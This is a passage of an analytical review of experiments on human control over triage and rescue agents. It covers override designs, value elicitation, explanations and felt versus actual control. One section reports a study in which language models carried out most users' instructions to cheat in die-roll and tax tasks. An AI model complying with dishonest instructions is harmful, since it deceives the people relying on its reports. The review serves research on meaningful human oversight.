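| Moral load | χ²(3, N = 19) = 9.44 | Lower than in the solo round (Z = −2.48), the advice design (Z = −2.86) and the divided design (Z = −2.91) |
| Liking | χ²(2, N = 21) = 10.3 | Lowest score |
| Believability | χ²(2, N = 21) = 9.46 | Lower than in the advice design (Z = −2.3) and the divided design (Z = −2.4) |

The overall difference in moral load was significant at p < 0.05. For liking and believability, Van den Bosch and colleagues report p < 0.001, but the test values in the table correspond to p-values of about 0.006 and 0.009, which are still significant. The researchers made six pairwise comparisons of moral load and don't mention correcting for the number of tests. With a standard correction, the autonomous design would still differ significantly from the other two designs, but not from the solo round.

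The lower moral load with the autonomous agent is not clearly a benefit. Participants rated moral load through four statements, three of which concerned their own choices, such as "I felt uncomfortable with some of my choices". With this agent, they made no choices about patients. The fourth statement was about whether they felt responsible for the patients' well-being. A low score could therefore mean that participants had stopped feeling responsible or had little to rate. It could also mean that the agent had relieved them of a burden, since some described their triage decisions as oppressive.

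The liking scores fit the second possibility better than the first. If participants had mainly felt relief, they might have liked the round more, but several told the experiment leader that they felt less involved. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that participants did not see the agent as a teammate because it gave them too few cues about what it was doing.

Participants did not find the task less difficult when the agent made every decision. They may have rated how hard triage is in general rather than how hard their own part was. The believability ratings are also ambiguous, because participants may have doubted either the simulation or the idea that a hospital would let an agent decide alone. Neither rating measures how good the agent's decisions were.

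### Three possible reasons for the poor reception

The experiments cannot show why people disliked the autonomous design, because it differed from the others in several ways at once. People may have objected to an agent making moral decisions at all or to having no override, or the questionnaire may have produced an agent that represented their values badly.

The interviews support the second explanation most directly. The professionals themselves mentioned the missing override, and the one who favoured the design wanted to add it. They had also valued the override in the divided design, but it did not make them feel responsible for the patients the agent kept. An override may therefore restore a feeling of control but not of responsibility, which seems to depend more on who makes the decision.

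*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists modifying, pausing, stopping, replanning, restricting and transferring what a machine is doing as forms of override, and warns that a takeover button offers little protection to an operator who lacks enough information, training, access or time. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) classifies interventions by the mental effort they require, which it says depends mainly on how much planning is involved. On that view, a doctor in the middle of a shift could probably cancel one placement more easily than rewrite a value rule, though a doctor who has already lost track of the patients may be unable to do either.

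The third explanation concerns both the questionnaire and how the software used the answers. Van den Bosch and colleagues concluded that direct questions about age, gender, marital status and profession had not prompted participants to reflect deeply. They suggest eliciting values through dialogue, or through immersive situations that evoke the emotions involved in such decisions. Neither method would have corrected the software's scoring rule, however.

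In the experiment, participants said whether health care workers should be more or less eligible for an intensive care bed when beds are scarce. Suppose a participant answers "more" and has no other preferences about social groups. A 45-year-old teacher with severe symptoms and average fitness arrives while all three intensive care beds are free. The teacher gets −1 for profession and 0 for everything else:

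*3 + (−1 ÷ 5) = 2.8*

The teacher scores below the 3 required for intensive care, so the agent sends the teacher to the ward. No health care worker is competing for a bed, and the participant never said that teachers should receive less care when beds are available. If the participant had expressed no preference about profession, the teacher would have scored exactly 3 and received intensive care. The participant stated who should go first in a shortage, but the rule uses that answer to set everyone's level of care even when there is no shortage.

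As with the office worker described earlier, any negative total sends a severely ill patient to the ward, even if the total is negative only because of low fitness. Participants who tried to save intensive care beds probably did the reverse and sent the fitter patients to the ward. Van den Bosch and colleagues do not discuss this effect of their thresholds, but it follows from the published rule and could explain part of the autonomous team's poorer compliance with the guidelines and lower patient survival.

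The harsher rule cannot explain all the results. The divided design used the same rule and achieved the best compliance, perhaps because people handled the borderline cases and could take patients back from the agent. A bad rule probably does more damage when nobody can correct it. The harsher rule also cannot explain why the professionals in the interview study were uncomfortable with their agent, because that agent's rule was more forgiving. With the same preference, it would have given the teacher 2.75 points, above its threshold of 2.5 for intensive care. The professionals' short questionnaire may have contributed to their discomfort.

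Researchers could separate the explanations by testing four versions of the autonomous agent, combining the presence or absence of an override with either the simple questionnaire or a more detailed way of eliciting values whose results participants check. If an override made people comfortable even when they never used it, autonomy alone would be a poor explanation for their dislike of the agent. If they remained uncomfortable even when they had an override and the agent represented their values well, an objection to machines making moral decisions would look like a much stronger explanation.

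### Instructing a machine by rules, examples or goals

Research on cheating is another reason to examine how people instruct an agent. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten die rolls. Participants earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by overstating their rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

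| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Specified which number the machine should report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three example datasets to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they can get a machine to do it without spelling out the dishonest act. Someone can turn a dial towards profit and leave the method to the machine, but they can hardly deny what they asked for if they write "report a 6 whenever I roll a 1".

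The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, so they classed a participant who moved it slightly towards profit as a partial cheat. This could exaggerate the gap between the conditions, but the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers directly. The explanation for these results is less certain than the results themselves, because questions about participants' moral emotions produced no clear answer.

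The value questionnaire falls between rules and goals. The agent follows exact rules, but the doctor states only general preferences and never writes "send this teacher to the ward". This distance from the decision could make it easier to express a preference whose consequences the doctor would not want to carry out in person. The comparison is limited because participants in the cheating studies stood to gain money and did not choose between patients. Köbis and colleagues also note that their tasks had no social component and that future research should cover teams. They recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret an instruction, and this advice still applies to value elicitation.

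They also found that a human who receives an instruction can act as a second moral check. In two later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, all released by the end of 2024, carried out about 60% of them in a tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. Adding explicit prohibitions to the user's instructions considerably reduced the models' compliance.

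The triage agent could not refuse a preference, even one that a nurse might have objected to. Van der Waa and colleagues give favouring patients by marital status as an example of a bias that ethical guidelines prohibit, but the later experiment's questionnaire let participants request it, and the agent applied it.

After trying the task and delegating it to both kinds of agent, 74% of the participants in the two later studies said they would rather do it themselves in future. The professionals' preference for making their own decisions may therefore partly reflect a more general reluctance to delegate.

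### Whether control beforehand can be meaningful

People who accept control in advance point out that it gives them time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues weigh this against a loss of context, because a person who decides earlier knows less about the situation in which the decision will take effect. In real time, a person knows more about the situation but may have too little time to think. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes a US delegation's argument that an operator who approves a weapon's recommended strikes by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". A doctor who thought carefully about scarce beds the day before may therefore exercise more judgement than one who clicks through recommendations during a rush.

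*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that people write "advance control directives" before deploying an autonomous weapon, so that someone can be responsible for actions too fast to supervise. It uses the term "command" instead of "control", and leaves open whether this approach amounts to meaningful human control.

It matters whether a machine carries out a moral decision or makes one, but the change from one to the other is gradual, as three examples from Van Diggelen and colleagues show. A guided torpedo only carries out the decision of the people who fired it. An intelligent naval mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, so its target is less precisely defined. An unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has more freedom to interpret its orders.

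The triage agent had no freedom in this sense, because it followed a fixed formula. But the doctor who was supposed to be in control had made only some of the decisions in that formula. The researchers chose how many points each preference was worth, what score a patient needed for intensive care, and, in the interview study, who got the last bed in a tie. The outcomes could still be traced to someone, because people had made these decisions in advance.

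Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that control in advance seems to contribute little to meaningful human control. They cite the professionals' tendency to distance themselves from the agent's decisions, and the better results in their own experiment when people had direct control. These findings are much stronger evidence against relying on a short questionnaire that nobody revised, in a task where a doctor could have intervened, than against relying on careful instructions that people have tested and corrected over several rounds. Van den Bosch and colleagues also accept that people can have some meaningful control in advance if they define when and how the agent may act.

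Whether the autonomous design counts as meaningful human control also depends on how control is defined. Van der Waa and colleagues require that humans experience control, so the design as they tested it did not qualify. The tracking and tracing conditions don't require that experience. Under them, an agent could be under meaningful control even if its supervisor felt powerless, provided that it responded to the right moral reasons and someone understood what it would do.

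A US directive discussed in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* offers a compromise in which a weapon should ask for further input or stop if it cannot complete an attack in line with its operator's intentions. A triage agent could similarly ask the doctor before sending a severely ill patient to the ward while intensive care beds are free. But this works only if the agent can recognise that it is departing from the doctor's intentions and someone is available to answer. A rescue robot that has lost contact underground would have to stop or continue on its existing instructions, and stopping could mean leaving a victim behind.

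## What the agent explains and whether people use it

To know when to take a case back from an agent, or correct its rules afterwards, a doctor needs a reasonably accurate understanding of how the agent decides. All three triage designs rely on explanations to provide this. Van der Waa and colleagues designed their agents to give three types of explanation and asked the seven health care professionals whether these helped.

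### Three types of explanation

Suppose a severely ill man of 70 with low fitness is waiting, and the agent recommends intensive care.

A confidence explanation shows how sure the agent is, for example by stating that it was right about 41 of 50 similar patients. The agent could also show those earlier cases, but reviewing them would take the doctor much longer than reading the count. The count only makes sense if later events can prove the agent right or wrong. The count can support a prediction that the man will survive in intensive care, but not a judgement that he should get the last bed ahead of someone else.

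A feature attribution shows which facts about the patient influenced the choice. The agent might list severe symptoms and low fitness as reasons for intensive care, and the man's age as a reason against it, too weak to change the outcome. A doctor can take in such a list or chart quickly, and may notice a fact that should not have counted. But the list doesn't explain why age counted against him, and people interpret these lists differently. Van der Waa and colleagues also cite research showing that feature attributions can be unreliable, misleading or manipulated.

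A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one choice over another. For example, the agent might explain that it recommended intensive care rather than the ward because a man is too unfit to recover with less care. Limiting the answer to one comparison keeps it short, but the agent has to identify which comparison the doctor means. "Why intensive care?" could mean "why not the ward?" or "why him and not the woman next to him?"

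The designs use different types because they leave the doctor with different things to check:

| Design | What the agent explains | Type | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Its recommendation | Confidence and feature attribution | The doctor can judge whether to trust the advice and look for bias |
| Advice | Why it did not recommend what the doctor chose | Contrastive | The doctor's own choice supplies the comparison |
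| Divided | Why a patient went to the doctor or the agent | Contrastive | There are only two possibilities, a moral decision or a routine one |
| Divided | What it intends to do with its own patients | Feature attribution | There is no obvious alternative to compare |
| Autonomous | The decisions it makes | Feature attribution | The doctor can read it quickly, and it needs little bandwidth |

All the designs require explanations that match the agent's actual reasoning. The advice agent in the study met this requirement only loosely. Its feature attributions listed the five facts that the ten laypeople behind its advice had most often named as important. The list showed what the laypeople believed had influenced them, which may differ from what actually did. The other two agents generated their explanations during the task from the professional's own answers, so their explanations could more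 easily match the rules.

### What the professionals did with them

After the advice round, most of the professionals said they had been too rushed to take in the explanations and so could not properly judge them. One complained that "all that text took too much time to read" and suggested a visual form. Another ignored the explanations because he believed the agent represented other doctors. The same assumption led some professionals to defer to its advice.

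Participants still rated the explanations neutral to slightly positive for usefulness, with an average of 3.38 out of 5. After the divided round, four said they had not used the explanations much, but all of them called explanations important. One thought it would have been "very unpleasant" to work without them. Knowing that an explanation is available can be reassuring even to someone who rarely opens it. But people are likely to say yes when an interviewer asks whether explanations are important, so these answers are weak evidence that the explanations helped.

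One professional said of working with the autonomous agent, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". The two who found the pace uncomfortable seldom read any explanations. The other five said they did, and Van der Waa and colleagues report an average rating of 3.67 out of 5 for how well the explanations helped them understand the agent's reasoning. Five whole-number ratings can't average 3.67, so the figure may include a sixth person.

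All the professionals felt they learned more from watching the autonomous agent than from reading its explanations. Watching it handle many patients in a row is a good way to notice that a rule has gone wrong, but is less useful for finding out which rule. A doctor who sees a young nurse get a bed ahead of an older shopkeeper can't tell whether age or profession made the difference, and so doesn't know which answer to change in the next value elicitation.

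Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that the professionals "almost never" reviewed explanations, which is hard to reconcile with five of the seven saying they read them in the last round. The researchers don't report how often anyone opened an explanation, so the interviews show that time pressure discouraged reading but not how much the professionals read.

Across the designs, the professionals most often asked for an explanation when the agent's decision differed from their own. With the autonomous agent, only two of the five who read explanations did so for this reason, and the other three were curious about its decisions in general. Asking only after a disagreement saves time, but it misses cases where the doctor and the agent make the same mistake.

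*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a similar habit in an experiment where people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation, and then chose again. They spent much less time on the suggestion and explanation when the suggestion matched their first choice. Some failed tests of whether they had paid attention to the explanations. The paper attributes this to people skipping the details when a task is easy and the suggestion unsurprising, rather than to a lack of effort.

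In the divided round, five of the professionals wanted back the survival statistics they had seen in the advice round. They had understood these as an explanation of the agent's reasoning, but the statistics described the patient and did not show how the agent had reached its advice. The statistics were probably popular because they were short, already on the patient's card, and directly relevant to the doctor's decision.

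People may also benefit from looking at evidence rather than explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used an AI's explanations more often also said they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less. The correlation for explanations was small (0.26), and people who are already sceptical may prefer to check the evidence.

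### Why explanations may not prevent overtrust

One purpose of the explanations was to stop people from trusting the agent too much, but people who already do see little reason to read them. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this may be why the professionals read so little, and call for more research on it. Time pressure is the other obvious reason, and we can't tell from the interviews how much each contributed. The two may also reinforce each other. *MDEF-AI*, a paper on evaluating clinical decision support, cites work in which a high mental load made people rely more on AI, so a busy doctor may both read less and defer more.

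Getting people to read the explanations would not necessarily solve the problem. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6% of the time) than without them (69.9%). When the advice was wrong, they corrected it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, not a significant difference. Explanations improved results overall because people accepted more of the correct advice, but according to the paper, this does not show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

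*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model changed how often people relied on an AI's predictions, but not how accurate their decisions were. In an exploratory analysis, people distinguished correct from incorrect predictions most clearly when they saw the prediction alone.

A possible reason is that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which is critical of explainable AI as a whole, cites earlier experiments that found this. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. If the presence of an explanation is enough to increase trust, an explanation could do harm even if nobody reads it, because a doctor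 may feel safer just knowing that it is available.

The evidence from health care is more mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But three of the 11 studies it reviewed on matching trust to an AI's competence also found overreliance or related biases, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short, as it always was in the triage simulation.

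An agent could try to give explanations only to people who would benefit from them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations when a person's trust is low, on the hypothesis that sceptical people will examine them more critically and reject good advice less often. This might help a doctor who ignores a sound recommendation. A doctor who trusts the agent too much needs a different kind of information, such as the strongest reason against the recommendation, and should see it without having to ask.

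### Explaining an instruction before it takes effect

Van der Waa and colleagues proposed "consequential explanations" for instructions whose effects come late, because the professionals had not felt that stating their values gave them control. One example is a simulation in which the agent previews its behaviour under new instructions.

For example, if a doctor wanted to give health care workers priority, the agent could apply the new rule to the previous day's patients and report that, under it, two severely ill teachers would have gone to the ward while intensive care beds were free. In the firefighting experiment, the explanations instead described the possible consequences of a single decision the team was about to make.

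Zhang (2022), in *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, a master's thesis at Delft, tested whether explanations make people feel more in control when the effects of their instructions are delayed. Before leading a simulated rescue, participants ranked five characteristics of victims, including age, level of injury and difficulty of rescue, and chose whom to favour on each, such as younger or older people. They could then only watch as a robot chose whom to save. The robot compared victims on the highest-ranked characteristic first and moved down the list if that did not settle the choice.

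Zhang asked a part-time firefighter to compare five versions of the explanations. The firefighter thought a combination of two kinds would most improve his sense of control. The robot first stated whom it would rescue and which characteristic had decided this. It then gave a counterfactual explanation, stating whom it would have rescued if the participant had ranked the characteristics differently.

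In the main experiment, 17 of the 34 participants received these explanations. They rated their control at 3.10 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.12 for those who received none (p = 0.869). With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real difference of up to about 0.4 points, but the result shows no sign of the improvement Zhang expected.

The explanations seemed to help participants anticipate what would happen next. When Zhang paused the simulation to question them, participants with explanations answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 26% for those without (p = 0.036). However, two of the six questions were about whom the robot would rescue next and why, which the explanations stated. Three more were about what the robot would do if a victim's details were different, which resembles the counterfactual part of the explanations. Participants may therefore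 have remembered the text rather than understood the robot better.

Participants who anticipated the robot better also tended to feel more in control (a correlation of 0.42). The group with explanations anticipated it better, but this was not enough to raise the group's average rating of control. Six participants said they did not feel involved enough, and one mentioned being unable to override the robot's choice. Four had missed some of the information. Zhang had made the robot faster because the task was too easy in a pilot study, and this probably recreated the time pressure that had kept the professionals from reading.

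The explanations also appeared only after the robot had started work, when participants could no longer change their ranking. The thesis therefore did not test a preview, which would let people revise their ranking before the robot acted on it. Of the 17 participants who received explanations, 13 agreed that these would help them state their values next time, but the experiment ended before they could try.

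Unlike the professionals, some of Zhang's participants felt that stating their values gave them control. One of them, who had received no explanations, felt in control because the robot's rescues matched the values they had entered. Some people may therefore feel in control without explanations, as long as they see their instructions carried out.

### Matching explanations to workload

Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that researchers should pay at least as much attention to when and how an agent explains as to what it explains. They also wanted agents to adjust their explanations to a person's workload.

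Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork*, compared four agents with 60 people in an eight-minute simulated rescue. One agent varied the amount of explanation at random. The other three adapted it to estimates of the participant's workload, trust or performance.

The agent that explained less when workload rose earned more trust than the random one (3.77 compared with 3.43), but did not significantly improve the team's score. Teams scored worse with the agent that explained more when performance fell, averaging 19.2 compared with 25.0. Verhagen and colleagues think this is because struggling participants had the most to read. Yet participants were more satisfied with this agent's explanations than with the random agent's. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether explanations help, which is another reason to be cautious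 about the professionals' favourable ratings.

An agent that adapts to workload also has to estimate it correctly. A poster by Lei, a Delft student who worked on the 2023 experiment, describes an agent that gives a suggestion with confidence, feature and counterfactual explanations when estimated workload is low. As the estimate rises, the agent drops the explanations one by one until only the suggestion remains. But the estimates barely correlated with how busy participants said they were (−0.1), so the agent may often have shortened its explanations at the wrong moments.

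*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes explanations of two to three seconds when workload is high and longer ones when it falls. People can't read much text in two or three seconds. *Less or More* (2025), a study of recommendations on very small devices, found that explanations slowed people down, but that structured ones slowed them less than unstructured text. This supports the professionals' request for a more visual presentation.

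Explanations do not always make a task more demanding. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people working on an optimisation task reported less mental demand and effort with explanations than without. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) found no significant difference in mental load or learning speed, though people tended to learn faster with explanations. These results may not hold in a task where patients deteriorate while the doctor reads the explanations.

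In the autonomous design, the doctor can't change any decision during the shift, so the agent could save its explanations for the review before the next value elicitation. It could group them by rule and start with the patients whose placement depended on the doctor's stated values. Waiting would not suit the divided design, where the doctor needs the explanation while there is still time to take a patient back from the agent.

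## Whether feeling in control matches having control

In the interview study, the professionals felt most in control with the advice agent and not at all with the autonomous one. Van den Bosch and colleagues later tried to quantify such differences by measuring perceived, normative and moral control separately. Their participants' ratings of control barely differed between designs, although the teams' decisions changed considerably.

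### How the experiment measured each kind of control

For perceived control, participants rated four statements on a five-point scale after each round. The statements covered difficulty keeping an overview of patients and beds, time pressure, whether participants had made appropriate decisions, and whether they had distributed care well. Participants also saw four randomly chosen patients from the round, along with the decisions about them, and reported how content they were with those decisions.

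To measure normative control, the researchers had an ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience judge which placements complied with the guidelines. He spent three hours beforehand going through all 64 patient cards, deciding for each patient whether intensive care, the ward and home treatment would each be compliant. A team's score was the share of its 16 placements that he had approved. The researchers acknowledge that several experts would have been better than one.

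To measure moral control, the researchers compared each patient's placement with the participant's stated preferences about age, gender, marital status and profession. If a participant favoured married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, the ward scored 0 and home treatment scored −1. The participant's moral compliance was the average score over 16 patients.

### The decisions changed more than the ratings

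| Measure | Overall test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated control | χ²(3, N = 19) = 6.17 | No significant difference |
| Contentment with decisions | χ²(3, N = 21) = 3.74 | No significant difference |
| Compliance with guidelines | F(3, 60) = 18.79, p < 0.05 | Highest in the divided design, then the advice design |
| Agreement with stated values | F(3, 18) = 2.49, p = 0.09 | Close to zero in every round |
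| Number of surviving patients | F(3, 18) = 33.7, p < 0.01 | Highest in the advice and divided designs |

Overall, 54% of placements complied with the guidelines. There were too few beds for anyone to comply every time, so the remaining placements were not all mistakes. Compliance was lowest when participants worked alone, but not significantly lower than with the autonomous agent (t(20) = 1.57). The divided design clearly outperformed the autonomous one (t(20) = 8.37) and outperformed the advice design by a smaller margin (t(20) = 3.31).

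The advice design probably saved the most patients, although the divided design complied best with the guidelines. The patient health model calculated who was still alive after one simulated day. Survival differed much more clearly between the advice design and the solo round (t(20) = 7.1) than between the divided design and the solo round (t(20) = 2.26), and it also differed between the two designs (t(20) = 2.81). Participants may have saved lives by breaking the guidelines, for instance by keeping an intensive care bed free for someone sicker. But each design had its own series of patients, so the advice design may have had patients who were easier to save.

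According to the abstract, participants "were able to exercise more control" with the advice agent and in the divided design. In one sense, the experiment's setup guaranteed this, because the researchers let participants influence decisions in those rounds but not in the autonomous one. The compliance results add some evidence that participants used this influence well. But neither direct measure of perceived control showed that they felt more in control.

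Van den Bosch and colleagues also conclude that their measures of subjective control were sensitive enough to detect differences between the designs. As evidence, they cite believability, engagement and moral load, but they had not originally defined any of these as subjective control. They also say that people were more likely to be dissatisfied with the autonomous agent's decisions, but that difference was not statistically significant.

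Compliance also doesn't clearly show that the participant controlled the team. In the divided design, the agent placed some of the patients, so a good score could partly reflect the agent's formula. The autonomous agent did worse with the same formula, which suggests that the human contributed something, but its patients were different. The researchers could check this without recruiting more participants by running the autonomous agent on the divided design's 16 patients and comparing the scores.

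### An agent that appeared to disobey its own instructions

Average moral compliance was −0.02 in the solo round, 0.12 with advice, −0.22 in the divided design and −0.14 with the autonomous agent. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that participants may have had no moral beliefs about these characteristics, or that the patient cards were too abstract to engage them, but they mainly blame the value questionnaire.

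None of this explains the result for the autonomous agent. The agent had no hidden values, and its formula gave extra points to the patients the participant had said they favoured. If the measure worked, this agent should have scored above zero. It scored −0.14, which means that, by this measure, it decided slightly against the participants' stated values. The standard deviation was only 0.11, so if that figure describes differences between the 21 participants, the average was almost six standard errors below zero.

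The scoring method probably explains this. Suppose a participant favours health care workers, and a nurse arrives with mild symptoms. Any sensible doctor would send her home, but the measure counts this as a violation of the participant's values. The researchers wanted to know how participants would choose between medically equal patients, but they scored every placement, including those that depended almost entirely on symptoms. A participant could therefore follow their values whenever two similar patients competed for a bed and still get a score near zero.

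Some of the published numbers are also hard to interpret. Moral compliance with the advice agent had a standard deviation of 0.98. On a scale from −1 to 1, this is possible only if nearly every participant's average was close to −1 or 1, which is implausible over 16 varied patients. The researchers may have calculated the scores differently than they describe.

The experiment therefore can't show whether any design gave people moral control. A better test would score only the decisions in which medically similar patients compete for the same bed. Researchers could also ask participants afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate, as van der Waa and colleagues suggested in 2021. The question about contentment was close to this, but Van den Bosch and colleagues used it to measure perceived control. Someone can be content with a decision they had no influence over,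 so the answers may have been better evidence of moral agreement than of control.

### Why the two triage studies disagree about felt control

The number of participants partly explains why the difference in self-rated control was not significant. With four conditions, the test statistic had to reach about 7.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level, but it was 6.17. The statistic for moral load, with the same number of participants, was 9.44. These values are fairly close, so the results do not establish that the designs affected moral load but not felt control.

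The wording of the questions probably matters more. None of the four statements mentions control or the participant's ability to change a decision. Three, including "I felt time pressure when making my choices", refer to the participant's own choices or decisions. Someone who disagreed with this statement because the autonomous agent left them nothing to do would presumably get a higher control score. A reviewer of the paper also noticed that participants might consider only their own decisions, not the agent's, when rating the distribution of care.

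The four statements come from a list of eight that Van der Waa and colleagues used to start conversations in the interview study. Van den Bosch and colleagues used the other four, including the one about responsibility for patients, in their measure of moral load. Participants' moral load was lowest with the autonomous agent, and the professionals in the interview study also felt least responsible with it. The studies' findings may therefore be more consistent than their results for "control" suggest.

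In the interviews, the professionals were free to bring up the missing override themselves, and they did so repeatedly. The fixed order of their rounds may also have made them feel its absence more. The order in the experiment was random, so participants had an even chance of working with the autonomous agent before the divided design, when they did not yet know what they were missing.

Differences between professionals and laypeople may also have mattered. A professional knows what it is like to be responsible for a patient and may notice a loss of control sooner. The laypeople were new to both triage and the agents. They reported a fairly good overview and not too much time pressure, but they also found the task difficult, and some told the experiment leader they worried about whether they had done the right thing. Their ratings therefore seem an unreliable guide even to what they felt.

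Van den Bosch and colleagues also blame memory, since participants had to recall how a decision had felt. They suggest having people make the same decision again and interviewing them about it. Memory is a weaker explanation for the disagreement between the studies, because the professionals too answered most questions after the task, although they had thought aloud during it.

The simplest explanation is that the questionnaire measured how well participants thought they had coped, while the interviews were about whether they could influence the agent. Researchers could test this by presenting the designs in random order and asking both groups directly whether they could have changed the team's decisions.

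Van der Waa and colleagues concluded that the professionals felt more in control the more they felt they were collaborating. The findings don't quite support this, because the professionals felt most in control with the advice agent, which they experienced as support rather than collaboration. The professionals' sense of control seems to have depended on being able to influence decisions directly, whether or not they saw the agent as a teammate.

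### Four combinations of felt and actual control

Van den Bosch and colleagues draw on perceptual control theory, a theory in psychology in which control means reaching a goal despite disturbances that would otherwise prevent it. This suggests a practical test. A doctor has actual control over a decision if the outcome would change when the doctor has a good reason to change it, even if the agent is heading towards a different outcome. The doctor's feelings are a separate matter, which leaves four possible combinations:

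| | The doctor has control | The doctor lacks control |
|---|---|---|
| **The doctor feels in control** | Two patients need the last intensive care bed. The agent passes both to the doctor in time, and the doctor chooses one for a moral reason. | The doctor gives the last bed to the patient the agent recommends, believing that the advice reflects other doctors' experience. It actually comes from laypeople who assumed unlimited beds. |
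| **The doctor does not feel in control** | The doctor has tested and corrected the agent's rules over several shifts. The agent places patients as the doctor intended, but the doctor feels powerless while watching. | The agent sends a severely ill teacher to the ward while intensive care beds are free. The doctor never intended this rule and cannot change the placement. |

A doctor who wrongly feels in control is the most worrying case, because nothing prompts the doctor to look for a problem. In a triage experiment by Van der Stigchel and colleagues, one group received sound advice and another received biased advice. The exploratory results suggested that participants might not have enough control to correct the bias. This experiment came closer to testing actual control than the comparison of the three designs, because it introduced a bias and examined whether people corrected it.

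A less obvious problem is a doctor who has control without feeling it. Neither triage study created this situation, because participants could not correct an agent's rules between rounds. Such a doctor might stop checking the agent and so give up control, much as several professionals lost interest in supervising the autonomous agent.

In their 2023 proposal for military teams, van Diggelen and colleagues listed a measure called "moral ability" that would help distinguish these cases. It assesses whether the person had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to make the right decision and understand its moral complications. For someone who gives instructions in advance, it also includes predicting the moral context accurately enough. The 2025 triage experiment did not measure moral ability separately, so it could not identify participants who felt in control but lacked the knowledge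 or time to exercise it.

### What research on the sense of agency adds

Psychologists have long studied the gap between felt and actual control, usually in research on the sense of agency. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) describes this sense as something the mind constructs from timing, expectations and context, rather than a direct perception of cause and effect. People can feel in control when they are not, and can lack that feeling when they play a central part in causing an outcome.

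An experiment by Wen and colleagues, described in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, shows that help can create a false sense of control. Participants pressed keys to move a dot towards a square. In one condition, a computer ignored any key press that would have moved the dot away from the square. Participants did not notice the help, performed better and reported more control over the dot, although the computer executed fewer of their commands. In triage, an agent that improves results without the doctor noticing its help might similarly make the doctor feel more in control while reducing their influence.

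People can also feel less in control than they are when they act through others. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes research in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they ordered someone else to act than when they acted themselves. The person who received the order also had a weaker sense of agency than someone who chose freely. This may help explain why the professionals did not experience value elicitation as control, since they were in effect giving orders. If so, better questionnaires or explanations may not fully restore the feeling of control, even if they improve actual control.

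People may be poor judges of their own agency, so some researchers use an implicit measure called intentional binding. When people act voluntarily, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they are. A shorter estimate of the interval is therefore supposed to indicate a stronger sense of agency.

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) applied this to people supervising a simulated aircraft. When an alarm warned of a conflict, participants chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. They then saw whether it had worked and estimated the time between the button press and this feedback. According to *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, the researchers automated these steps to four degrees. The more they automated, the longer participants judged the interval to be, which suggests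 a weaker sense of agency. The binding measure was also related to what participants said about their agency.

If this held generally, researchers could use binding to check the questionnaires in triage experiments. But later results are less consistent. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* reports an experiment in which people felt less in control with a virtual partner than alone, yet perceived a shorter interval between their action and its outcome, which indicates a stronger sense of agency.

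*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* reports an experiment with cadets as drone operators that does not show such a split, although it looks similar. Implicit agency rose with the moral difficulty of the situation, and reported responsibility fell when an AI was present, so the two changes came from different comparisons.

The 2026 study *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. A triage researcher would therefore need to validate the measure in human-agent teams before using it. Even then, it would measure only the doctor's feeling of control, not whether the doctor could have changed the placement.

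### What accountability requires

Van den Bosch and colleagues give two reasons for making a person responsible for a team's compliance with guidelines. They think people are better at judging whether a vague guideline applies in a particular situation, and people, unlike robots, have legal personhood. Legal personhood explains why a court can hold a doctor to account, but not why that would be fair. The researchers accept indirect control only if the human can avert violations of moral standards and accepts full responsibility. The professionals who watched the autonomous agent could not intervene and did not feel responsible, so they met neither condition during the shift.

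Feeling responsible for a decision does not give a person control over it. In experiments on AI in security decisions, *Who is controlling whom?* found reasons to doubt that people can control an AI whose behaviour is hard to predict. It warns that people who keep the final decision risk becoming "moral scapegoats" for the AI's mistakes. A conscientious doctor may accept blame for a placement they had no realistic chance of preventing.

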